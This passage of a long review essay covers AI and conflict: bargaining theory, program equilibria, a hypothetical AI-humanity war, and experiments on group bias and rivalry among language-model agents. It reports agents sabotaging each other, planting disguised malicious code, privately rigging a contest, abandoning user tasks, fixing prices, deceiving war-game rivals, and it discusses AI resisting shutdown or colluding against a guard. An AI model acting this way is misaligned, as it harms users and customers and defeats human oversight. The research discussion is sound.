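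### Serving rival principals

A machine with no motives of its own could still fight on behalf of people. Zador and LeCun concede that armies of superintelligent robots might one day fight a third world war, but they expect the robots to remain under human command, so that "we will have only ourselves to blame". This may reassure people who fear that machines will rebel, but it doesn't remove the risk that humans will use them to wage war.

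In a 2022 essay, *AI alignment with humans... but with which humans?*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that no AI system can be aligned with everyone's values at once, because people's religious, political and personal values conflict. In *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that aligning AI would not by itself make the world morally better. Most people care mainly about themselves and those close to them, and he expected them to use obedient AI to serve those interests.

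Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who took part in the 2019 debate, worried that AI could concentrate more power in the hands of people or companies whose interests already conflict with the common good. He pointed out that this would not require superintelligence.

Obedient machines could also make wars easier to start. In the example based on Fearon's model, the bargaining range between A and B was 0.25 wide, the same as their combined losses from fighting. If robots replaced soldiers and cut those losses by four-fifths, the range would shrink to 0.05. Slight overconfidence on both sides could then make a deal impossible. AI weapons might instead make war more destructive, which would widen the range but make any war that did happen much worse.

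### Programs that read each other

Fearon argues that some wars begin because leaders cannot prove how strong they are or bind themselves to a promise. Computer programs might be able to do both, because one program can read another's code.

Two countries deciding whether to arm can face a *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose each gets 3 if neither arms and 1 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each country does better by arming, whatever its rival does, so both arm and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

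In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered what would happen if each player left its decision to a program that could read the other player's program. Each country could submit a program that disarms if the other program is identical to it, and arms otherwise. If both do so, both disarm and get 3. Neither has a reason to switch, because a country that submitted anything else would face an armed rival and get at most 1. Game theorists call this a *program equilibrium*.

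Tennenholtz's program is fragile, because one extra space in the rival's code would make it arm. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier design in 2019. His program disarms outright with a small probability, such as 5%. Otherwise it simulates the rival's program and copies its choice. Two such programs would simulate each other simulating each other, but each step has a 5% chance of ending the chain. The chain ends after about 20 steps on average, and both countries disarm. A country that always arms gains little, because it finds its rival disarmed only 5% of the time.

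*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extended this work to private information. In the earlier example, B did not know whether A was strong, so it made a low offer that sometimes led to war. If A could prove its strength, B would offer slightly more than 0.7 to a strong A and slightly more than 0.3 to a weak one, and A would accept either way. B would keep almost 0.3 when A was strong, instead of the 0.05 it could expect from fighting.

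If A were weak, it would not volunteer the proof, but others could infer its weakness from its silence, because a strong A would have proved its strength. The ability to prove something is therefore often enough to reveal all the relevant facts.

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a case in which inspections do not prevent war. Inspectors who measure A's army also learn where its defences are weak, and B can use this knowledge in a surprise attack. If A is strong, it can expect 0.7 from a war, so it will refuse an inspection that leads to an offer of about 0.7 followed by a surprise attack. A's strength therefore stays secret, and the two sides fight.

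They propose making disclosure conditional. A's program would reveal everything if B's program had already committed not to exploit the weak point and to offer, for instance, 0.8 if A is strong. Otherwise, A's program would reveal nothing. Disclosure would benefit both sides, because A would get 0.8 instead of 0.7 and B would get 0.2 instead of 0.05. Clifton suggests that agents could also send copies of themselves to inspect each other and report back only the facts needed for a bargain.

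DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with these abilities can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could get if the others set out to punish it. These include outcomes in which nobody wastes anything on fighting. The proof shows that such outcomes are possible, but not that agents would find one or agree on which to adopt. DiGiovanni and Clifton present the result as an upper limit on cooperation, and noted in 2023 that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities.

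Verifiable promises would also prevent the war in the two-year example, where B attacked because it could not trust A to leave it 0.6 of the second year's prize. Bostrom points out that an AI might change its own goals so that it wanted to keep its word, and let others verify the change. Alternatively, A and B could build a new AI whose only goal was to carry out their treaty. Either method would also make the loser of a lottery for a crown or a holy site accept the result.

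### Why capable agents might still fight

Clifton doubts these abilities would arrive early enough. Designing an AI system that others can inspect may take a long time, and a country that stops to do it could fall behind one that does not. Early systems might also be able to start a destructive war before they could examine a rival's workings or build a trustworthy successor. They would then be little better than people at proving their strength or keeping promises.

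Reading a rival's code might not help much. A language model consists largely of billions of numbers set by training, and even its developers cannot tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Clifton suggests that running expensive simulations of a very complex rival may be the only way to learn how willing it is to fight. Whoever reads the code must also be sure that the rival will run that code and not a different version.

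Partial progress could even make things worse. Clifton warns that if agents became somewhat better at making credible threats, they might make more threats and end up carrying out more of them.

Better information and firmer promises are also less useful to agents that want to hurt each other. Suppose A and B each count every unit the other gets as a loss of half a unit to themselves. Each then gets some satisfaction from the other's losses in a war, so their bargaining range shrinks from 0.5–0.75 to about 0.58–0.67, a third of its former width. If each cared as much about harming the other as about its own gains, the range would vanish.

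An AI system could acquire spiteful preferences without anybody intending it. If developers keep whichever agents finish furthest ahead of their opponents, training will favour an agent that gives up 1 point to make its opponent lose 3, because it ends up 2 points further ahead. Clifton compares this to how spite may evolve in animals, and the boys in Tajfel's experiment made a similar choice when they took less money to stay ahead of the other group. Developers could avoid the problem by not rewarding agents for beating each other, although some of the tasks they train for, such as trading and war games, are competitive by nature.

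Two agents that don't want to cause harm and know everything about each other's strength can also fight if each has committed to demanding 70% of the same prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100. An agent that commits gets 70 if the other stays flexible, but only 10 if both commit and they fight. An agent that stays flexible gets 30 if the other commits and 50 if neither does. Committing is then the better choice for an agent that thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to commit. If both agents think so, both commit and each gets 10.

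The agents were uncertain about each other's demands, so inspecting each other's armies would not have helped. An agent could wait to see its rival's demand, but the rival might use the delay to claim 70 first.

Agents could reduce this danger by promising in advance to try a second round of bargaining under different rules if their demands clash. Clifton also discusses *surrogate goals*, which are meant to make threats harmless. A principal could design his agent to treat a threat to simulate clouds exactly as it would treat a threat against something he cares about. If bargaining failed, the other side would simulate the clouds, and nobody would be hurt. This works only if the other side finds the harmless threat as effective as a real one, because otherwise it will go back to making real threats.

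### War between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a war between people and AI systems. He considers systems that can plan strategically, have goals that conflict with ours and are about as powerful as us. Much weaker systems would be little threat, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain.

People and AI systems might disagree about who would win a war between them. It is hard to infer from an AI system's test scores how it would perform in a war, and there has never been a war of this kind. Some weapons that kill people, such as germs, would not harm software. Goldstein recognises that two sides can find a war's outcome hard to predict without disagreeing about it. But he expects people and machines to analyse the evidence differently, and he thinks many people would be overconfident because they could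 not imagine AI systems as anything but obedient servants.

Humanity would also be in B's position in the two-year example, facing a rival that was growing stronger. AI systems improve, sometimes in sudden jumps, as companies give them more data and computing power, and they may begin to improve themselves. People would therefore have B's reason to attack early, and AI systems that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first.

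The most obvious compromises would shift power too. If AI systems accepted an off switch, people could use it to demand further concessions, as the Finns feared Stalin would do with the islands. If people let AI systems improve themselves a little, they would face a stronger opponent in the next negotiation.

Goldstein thinks such a war would be hard to limit once it began. Human armies sometimes spare each other's civilians because each side has civilians to lose. AI systems might have no civilians or cities, and their data centres could be inside our cities. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore benefits from restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show it too. Human enemies can get that confidence from precedents and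 familiar boundaries, such as coastlines or the taboo on nuclear weapons, but people and AI systems may share none.

He proposes measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems more to gain from peace, for instance through trade. He also suggests giving them territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war could be about a border.

Goldstein's strongest argument is the one about shifting power, because it would apply even if both sides agreed on the odds. He is less convincing when he treats AI systems as a single side. Systems that belong to rival governments might have more in common with those governments than with each other. Goldstein himself recommends giving AI systems national loyalties to make it harder for them to unite.

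A more general objection is that powerful rivals usually learn to live with each other. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking the young, apparently because rodents are easier to catch there. Swimmers avoid jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them. In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), Fearon and the political scientist David Laitin found that neighbouring ethnic groups in Africa had lived in peace far more often than they had fought. Greater abilities would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also to avoid them or work with them, so its abilities alone don't show which it would do.

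These examples give good reason not to assume that a clash of aims with AI would end in war. But few of these rivals gained strength as quickly as Goldstein expects AI systems to, and rapid change makes promises unreliable. The wolves also benefit from the monkeys, whereas people might have little to offer systems that could do all the work themselves. A powerful neighbour can also be deadly without being hostile, as people have been to the many species they wiped out by clearing forests, usually without giving them any thought.

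### When AI agents get along too well

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, identifies three ways groups of AI agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when agents want the same outcome but fail to bring it about, as when two self-driving cars try to avoid each other but swerve the same way and crash. Conflict happens when agents with different aims fail to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation that harms other people, such as price fixing.

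The methods that prevent conflict can make collusion easier. Suppose two shops let their AI agents set the price of bread, and competition would bring it down to £1. If each agent can verify that the other will charge £2 as long as it does the same, customers will pay double. A program equilibrium works as well for fixing prices as for disarming, because the customers are not party to the deal. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple pricing programs learned to keep prices high in simulated markets, even without reading each other's code.

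Collusion would also undermine LeCun's idea of using one machine to stop another. If the two could make reliable deals, the one standing guard might overlook the other's actions in return for something it wanted.

Governments can likewise keep the peace at someone else's expense. In August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union signed a pact that secretly divided Poland between them. Nothing forced Hitler to keep the pact, and he broke it less than two years later. AI agents that could bind both governments to such a pact might have prevented the war between the two countries, but they would also have made the partition of Poland more secure.

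### Claims that experiments can test

Researchers can test several of these claims on existing AI agents. If models have learned in-group favouritism from human writing, they should favour agents that share an arbitrary label with them, as Tajfel's boys did. If survival is useful for nearly any goal, some agents should resist being switched off mid-task. If LeCun is right about the coffee robot, they should stop resisting once the task is done. Researchers can also train two sets of agents that differ only in their reward, and see whether agents rewarded for their lead over an opponent become more spiteful than agents rewarded for the points they score.

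To test the claims about bargaining, researchers can let agents read each other's instructions and count how many negotiations still end without agreement. They can also let two agents make binding commitments and see how often their demands add up to more than the prize. How developers train the agents may affect the results. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment in which an agent trained by trial and error failed to reach agreement with people more often than one trained to imitate human negotiators.

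No experiment can measure the odds of the war Goldstein describes, because nobody has built AI systems with that much power and independence. But researchers can test some of his assumptions, for example by showing people and AI systems the same evidence about a simulated battle and seeing whether they disagree about who will win.

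## Experiments on group bias among AI agents

Early studies of group bias in language models looked at what the models wrote. *I Am Not Them* (2024) reported a lasting bias against out-groups in models that had taken on a social identity, and in 2025 Tiancheng Hu and colleagues found that models wrote more warmly about "us" than about "them". *Truth or Tribe* (2026) gave agents personas and treated those with similar personas as a group. But a model can write an unkind sentence without giving anything up or harming anyone, so other researchers have asked agents to share out points, as Tajfel asked schoolboys to do.

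### Agents as schoolchildren

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) closely followed Tajfel's experiments. They ran 64 agents on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and told each one it was a boarding-school pupil in Group A or Group B. Each agent divided points between two other pupils using 13-column tables like Tajfel's. In one table, column 1 gave 18 points to one pupil and 6 to the other, and column 7 gave both pupils 12.

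When both pupils came from the same group, the average column the agents chose in this table was between 6.8 and 6.9, which is close to an even split. When only one pupil came from the agent's own group, the average fell to 4.17, near column 4, which gave the insider 15 points and the outsider 9. In another table, which let agents help an insider with less loss to the outsider, the average fell to 2.84, near column 3, which gave the insider 11 points and took 10 from the outsider.

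The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The average choice in the first table was 6.72, and the difference from the same-group choices was no larger than chance could explain. But a weaker bias returned, with an average of 6.38, when they added a note to the agents' profiles saying that no real humans were taking part. Wang and colleagues think the model has learned to treat humans fairly but does so only when it believes it is dealing with humans.

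These agents lost nothing by favouring their classmates. They were also told that their own final result depended on what others gave them, so they may have been seeking favours in return. Or the model may simply have written what a loyal classmate would say, because the prompt described one.

### Eight agents and ten points

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), MIT researcher Yujiao Chen tested how much of this bias remains when an agent has to give something up to act on it. Chen ran about 4,400 small societies of agents on fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three of Anthropic's Claude models.

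A typical society had eight agents with handles such as A1 and A2. Chen split them into two groups with names like Blue and Gold, and reshuffled the names for every society so that they carried no meaning. For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between two others, one from each group. Each agent had a log of what it had given and received, with everyone's group marked. By the end, the log had about thirty entries.

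Each agent then made a series of choices between two candidates, without remembering its other choices. Chen arranged the choices in pairs that differed in only one respect. For example, an agent might see the group labels but not its log in one choice, and both in the other. Any difference between the two answers would be due to the log. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the insider minus the points given to the outsider, so an agent that gave them 7 and 3 would score 4.

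Chen used two versions of the task. In the free version, the agent had to give away all ten points, as in earlier experiments of this kind on language models. In the costly version, it could keep as many points as it liked.

### When favouritism has a price

In the free version, a label alone produced strong favouritism. Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured insiders by more than 3 points without seeing any history, and the median among those twelve was about 6. When the same models could keep points for themselves, the median fell to about 2.

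Part of the effect depended on one sentence in the prompt: "Points go to them; you receive nothing either way." With this sentence, agents gave all ten points to one candidate in more than half of their choices. When Chen deleted it, that fell to a quarter. When agents could keep points themselves, they never gave all ten to one candidate, but kept about four and divided the rest almost evenly.

Tajfel's boys also had nothing of their own to lose, so the version in which agents give up nothing to help their group is closer to his experiment. The version that requires a sacrifice is a better guide to real disputes, where people usually have to give something up to help their own side.

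The agents' shared history mattered much more in the costly version, where it added between about 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Terra, for instance, favoured insiders by 2.25 points because of the label and by another 7.75 because of the history, so it gave them practically everything. In the free version, history added only 0.43 points on this model, because the label alone had already brought its favouritism close to the maximum.

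Favouritism generally grew with the number of rounds, although in some models it stopped growing after two. It also extended to newcomers who had a group label but no record of their own. The history also made most agents more generous overall. Agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points without it, and fewer than three with it on all but two models.

### Copying the group

To find out what the agents were learning from their logs, Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones. When the log showed everyone splitting their points evenly, favouritism was 0 to 1.6 points on every OpenAI model. When it showed the agent's own group favouring outsiders, every model favoured outsiders too, by 0.8 to 9 points.

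Many agents also judged individuals on their own records. In another invented log, both groups favoured themselves, but one insider had been stingy to the agent and one outsider generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest gave more to the stingy insider. Chen had hidden the group labels in this test. When the labels were visible, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o slightly favoured the insider instead.

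Chen concludes that the agents have no fixed preference for their own group. They do what they have seen their group do, and they use the label to decide which strangers to treat the same way.

This is a better explanation of why favouritism continues than of how it starts. In the live games, nobody told the agents to be partisan. In the first round they could base their choices only on the labels, and any favouritism in that round gave them something to copy in the next. In Chen's later experiments these opening rounds used the free version of the task, in which labels have their largest effect. A label that has only a small effect on one costly choice could therefore have a large effect overall if it starts a pattern that everyone then follows.

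### GPT-6 Astra and the newest Claude models

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, showed no apparent group bias in the live games, where it split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. It had started every game with an even split, so it never encountered unfair splits. When given an invented log in which each group favoured itself, it favoured insiders by 5.6 points.

Chen then showed Astra only part of the partisan log. Astra's favouritism was 0.2 points when it saw only its own past choices and 5.0 points when it saw only the other agents' choices. Astra was therefore following the other agents' choices rather than its own.

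Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. It split its points evenly in live games but favoured insiders by 5.7 points after the partisan log. Claude Opus 5.5 favoured them by only 0.8. When its group had favoured outsiders, Opus did too, by 3.2 points, and it gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy insider. Chen describes this as a built-in reluctance to favour its own side, but the experiment can't show what in Opus's training produced it.

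A developer who tested Astra only among copies of itself would probably conclude that it was impartial, and might be surprised by how it behaved among biased agents. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to test whole populations. They simulated societies of 100 simple learning programs that exchanged opinions and learned whom to trust. Some programs were more receptive to messages from others with the same arbitrary label.

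The population could divide into two camps that matched the labels or two camps unrelated to them, depending on how strong and how common this bias was. In some cases, the programs' trust divided along the labels even though their opinions did not. Testing the programs one at a time could reveal which were biased, but not how the population would divide.

### Betrayal and repair

Chen also tested how agents respond to mistreatment by their own group. For five scripted rounds, two named insiders targeted the agent while the rest of the group went along with them. On 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, the victim then gave much less even to insiders who had not taken part. Most victims kept 8 or 9 of their ten points rather than giving more to the other group. Persecution by the other group made some models favour their own side more and others less.

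Chen compared several ways of repairing the damage. At round 30, fifteen rounds after the persecution ended, GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism towards insiders was 2.3 points if nobody had done anything, 6.1 if the two culprits had apologised, 6.9 if they had returned the points they took, and 9.3 if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded them. On the stronger models, the victims still gave the culprits themselves almost nothing.

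These results fit Chen's explanation, because a victim learns from a reprimand what the group will tolerate, while an apology comes only from the people who did the harm.

The agents seemed less interested in rank than people often are. In societies with rich and poor groups, Chen offered every agent a free move to another group, with no change to the agent's wealth. No agent accepted on eight of the fifteen models, and agents on six others accepted at most 10% of the offers. Agents accepted more often when the richest group invited them, but mainly on the weaker models.

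### A town under threat

Dividing points unequally is a mild form of conflict. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for open hostility in a virtual town of 25 agents with jobs, homes and personalities. The researchers randomly divided the agents into groups of 12 and 13. Over three simulated days, the agents made plans, moved around the town and talked to one another.

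In some runs, the researchers repeatedly told the agents that they felt a material threat from the other group, to their safety and resources. In others, the threat was symbolic, to their values and traditions. There were also runs with both kinds of threat and runs with neither, ten of each. Another language model then identified the hostile acts. In one, an agent burst into a discussion, demanded attention and shouted about his plan to dismantle Group B.

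Material threat increased hostility more than symbolic threat did. In the researchers' statistical model, a one-unit increase in material threat multiplied the expected rate of hostile acts by about 1.4 (coefficient 0.33, on a log scale), while the same increase in symbolic threat multiplied it by about 1.2 (coefficient 0.16). When the agents already felt a material threat, adding a symbolic one made almost no difference.

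Each additional unit of peaceful contact between the groups in the previous hour was associated with a rate of hostile acts about 37% lower (coefficient −0.46). The researchers did not assign contact at random, so some of this association may reflect which agents chose to mix. Many studies of contact between people have the same problem.

The prompts repeatedly told the agents that they felt threatened, and the model acted accordingly. The researchers had also chosen a model that would express hostility, Mistral Small, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 suppressed it in preliminary tests. When the prompts said there was no threat, the agents were mostly neutral or cooperative, even though they were still divided into two groups.

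The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a model portrays a feud than of whether agents would start one. But it does show that the model had learned a good deal about hostility. Abdurahman and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with hostile replies, and strengthening it raised the average hostility of the model's responses to new situations from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

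### Labels among agents that want the same thing

Group labels can also impair cooperation when agents' goals don't conflict. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked groups of 9 to 25 agents to elect a leader. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. The group succeeded if one candidate won at least three-quarters of the votes within 20 rounds, and no agent stood to gain from a particular candidate winning.

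The agents ran on several families of models from different developers. When they could see each other's model family, they split into factions by family, but they formed no factions when they had no labels to go by. When the researchers gave them false family names, the factions followed the false names, and meaningless colours had a similar effect.

Across this game and a similar one, in which agents had to agree on whom to remove, visible labels reduced the success rate from 96% to 81%. The agents also generated 55% more text on average before reaching a decision. These results are consistent with Chen's, because agents could support members of their own faction without giving up anything they could have kept for themselves, although the whole group was worse off if it failed to agree. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding such labels from agents that don't need them.

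Group labels also influence which answers agents accept. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, along with the replies of seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. Without group labels, the models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.7% when the others belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another group. In a human experiment from 1990, the corresponding figures were 32%, 58% and 8%, so sharing a group with the others affected people much more than it affected the models.

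The models did not significantly discount human majorities, which fits Wang's finding that agents stopped favouring their own group when they thought the outsiders were human. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before answering, most of the group effect disappeared. Many current agents reason this way, but developers may use cheaper models that don't.

### Are the agents repeating what they have read?

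Social psychology textbooks describe Tajfel's experiments, so a model that favours its own group might only be repeating what was in its training data. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued in 2025 that researchers cannot distinguish this from social behaviour that emerges among agents. Chen replies that an agent reciting Tajfel would not follow its own group in favouring outsiders. This is a good answer to the claim that agents are repeating one famous result, but textbooks also describe conformity, and the experiment can't rule out that the agents learned it from them.

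Chen deals most directly with the objection that agents in these experiments give up nothing by their choices. When agents could keep points for themselves, the label lost most of its effect, so experiments without that option are weak evidence of what an agent would do when it had something to lose. The option may also reduce role-play, since the agents stopped making all-or-nothing splits. But points have no value to a model outside the game, and an agent may still be playing the part of someone who wants to keep them.

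An agent may also seem loyal to a group when it only remembers which individuals treated it well. Chen tested this by giving familiar candidates new names. When the group labels were hidden as well, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Agents that still favour insiders when only the labels are hidden may therefore be recognising them as individuals.

Chen's controls do less to answer the objection that the results depend on the wording of the prompt. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the effect of history fell from 3.8 points to about zero on GPT-4.1 mini and from 2.5 to 0.6 on GPT-4o. Only the nine stronger models showed a clear effect of history under all four wordings, and Chen limits the strong form of the claim to them.

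There are also broader reasons for caution. Jiaxu Zhou and colleagues, whose work Chen cites, found that 90% of studies of societies of language models broke at least one basic principle of validity. Fifteen of Chen's eighteen models come from a single company, and the tests on the three Claude models used only eight societies per condition.

### Do AI agents inherit group bias?

Chen's results suggest that the agents mostly copy their group's behaviour rather than inherit a fixed loyalty to their own side that they carry into every setting. They favoured outsiders just because they had seen their group do so, which an agent with a fixed loyalty would not do.

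The models must still have learned to copy from somewhere. Human writing is the obvious source, though later training may also have contributed. Most of the models also treated a meaningless label as some reason to prefer insiders, even when this lost them points and they had no behaviour to copy. They probably did inherit that preference from people, but its strength varies greatly between models, and Astra and Opus 5.5 showed almost none.

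The distinction affects what developers can do about the bias. They would have to train a fixed loyalty out of a model, but they can also weaken a copied one by hiding labels or making sure that the first agents in a system treat everyone fairly. Conversely, someone who wanted a partisan agent might only need to show it a partisan record, and Astra's perfect behavior in the live games gave no sign that this would work.

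The agents in Chen's experiments copied other agents. An agent working for one side of a human feud could learn from different records, such as years of emails in which its principals favour their friends and complain about their rivals. The experiments did not test whether an agent would learn its principals' biases from such records.

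## Simulations in which AI agents have opposed goals

The agents in Chen's societies belonged to different groups but had no conflicting tasks. Other researchers have tested whether agents settle or fight when they cannot all get what they want. Agents rewrote software in one 2026 simulation, led nuclear powers in another and tried to survive in a small town in a third. None of them had evolved a desire to dominate, so any fighting had to come from their instructions, situation or training.

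### Three copies of one model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment inspired by behaviour the researchers had seen in real use. They told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. The copies had four hours, and the researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

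The copies had conflicting goals because at most one could finish its task. All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged the others', using more aggressive methods over time. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the shared machine, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

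The copies had no reason to dislike one another, but each kept finding that the others had undone its work and mistook this for hostility. The others were only following instructions like its own. In some runs the agents realized this, left each other written apologies, removed the malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up. It ended in a truce if all three agreed on a way to end the conflict, such as standing down. The rest had not settled when time ran out. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled.

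The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and a related model, Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and made a truce. Anthropic concludes that skill at carrying out a task and willingness to settle are separate qualities, and that a more capable agent can use force sooner.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language made the program perform best. The agent working in Rust privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but were likely to favour Rust, and it won. This is similar to Powell's lottery for a crown, where the hard part is getting the loser to respect the draw. Here the losers accepted the result, even though the winner had helped to design the contest. But they also abandoned the tasks their users had set, and a user who wanted the program in another language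 might not have agreed.

With 120 runs, the margin of error on a share of 98% is about three percentage points, so the result is precise for this dispute but may not apply to others. Anthropic tested only its own models, and each run used copies of a single model. Agents from different companies might find it harder to guess each other's instructions.

### Price fixing and joint defection

Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a market where they all sold the same product, which they bought at a wholesale price of 10. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit. In this kind of market, which economists call *Bertrand competition*, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers should undercut one another until the price is close to 10.

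Agents with a private channel started colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one pointed out that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. With every direct channel removed, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

The sellers had opposed goals, but they avoided a costly conflict at their customers' expense. Hammond and his colleagues warned about this kind of collusion. The pricing programs that Calvano's team studied in 2020 had to learn to keep prices high through repeated play, whereas these agents could simply propose doing so.

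The agents did much worse in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though they could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced everyone's rewards.

The agents' similarity helps to explain both results. Copies of one model that have the same information tend to make the same choice. The sellers in the market all profited from charging a high price, while the agents in the prisoner's dilemma were all worse off because they all defected. Similarity is not enough for cooperation if an agent can't confirm what its copies are about to do. Tennenholtz's identical programs could cooperate in a single round because each could read the other's code before acting.

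Similar agents can also ruin a shared resource without hostility. In another experiment, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic expects agents with different histories and developers to behave less uniformly in practice. It does not report how many times it ran the market or the prisoner's dilemma, so these results show that agents can behave this way, but not how often.

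### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, simulated conflicts with much higher stakes. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had language models play the leaders of two fictional countries, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

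The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Newer versions have since superseded all three. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne cites a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which several earlier models tended to escalate simpler conflicts.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from its announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, with protests, sanctions and conventional war in between. When a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with a more extreme one. The rival saw the result but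 did not know it was an accident.

The models often misled each other. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low stakes, which made it seem reliable. At the middle levels of escalation, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced, and its rivals failed to adjust. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time.

In Fearon's theory, a threat means little if a bluffer would make it too. Threats had little effect in these games. Payne counted 285 explicit warnings of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the rival backed down on the next turn after only 27% of them.

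Models also differed when they played themselves. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4 and was over by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. But the two games used different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

### Were the weapons used or only threatened?

Payne's paper gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting weapons on alert, and elsewhere as the share that saw "tactical nuclear use", meaning strikes on military targets rather than whole cities. Since there were 21 games, both figures mean 20 of them. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for the college's website, also says that almost all the games involved the use of tactical nuclear weapons.

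The 95% figure can therefore refer to actual nuclear use, but it may be slightly too high. It counts every game that reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or above, and two of the options above that level were only threats to destroy cities. Payne notes three occasions on which a model made such a threat when nobody had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in three different games, and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, the number of games with nuclear use would fall from 20 to 17, or 81%. So the models used nuclear weapons in most of the games, probably 17 to 20 of them, though some of the strikes may have been accidents.

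All-out attacks on cities were much rarer. Gemini deliberately chose one. GPT-5.2 launched two, but both times it had chosen a less extreme option that the simulation's accidents then escalated. Claude threatened cities in 64% of its games but never attacked them.

After nuclear strikes, rivals usually held firm or escalated, though Payne gives differing figures for how often they backed down. His summary says that rivals de-escalated after 25% of tactical strikes. In the paper, that figure covers all nuclear actions, including alerts, and the figure for strikes is 18% in one passage and 14% in another.

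### No concessions

Eight of the 30 options involved giving ground, including a symbolic gesture of restraint, a ceasefire proposal, withdrawals of several sizes and surrender. No model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which models chose 45 times, or about 7% of the time. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they predict any concession will ruin their reputation.

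The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. The side with more territory won. Fighting weakened both armies, but the destruction did not otherwise count against the winner.

In Fearon's model, countries can settle because a war would destroy something they could have shared. Payne's game leaves out most of that loss, so a compromise would have saved the players little. The prompts also discouraged concessions. In one scenario, they told the leader that allies would defect at any sign of weakness, and in another that hesitation meant annihilation. Human players might also have refused to concede, but Payne did not include any for comparison.

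### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, and the models knew this, although half of these games ended in a decisive win well before the deadline. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, they won as follows:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
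|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

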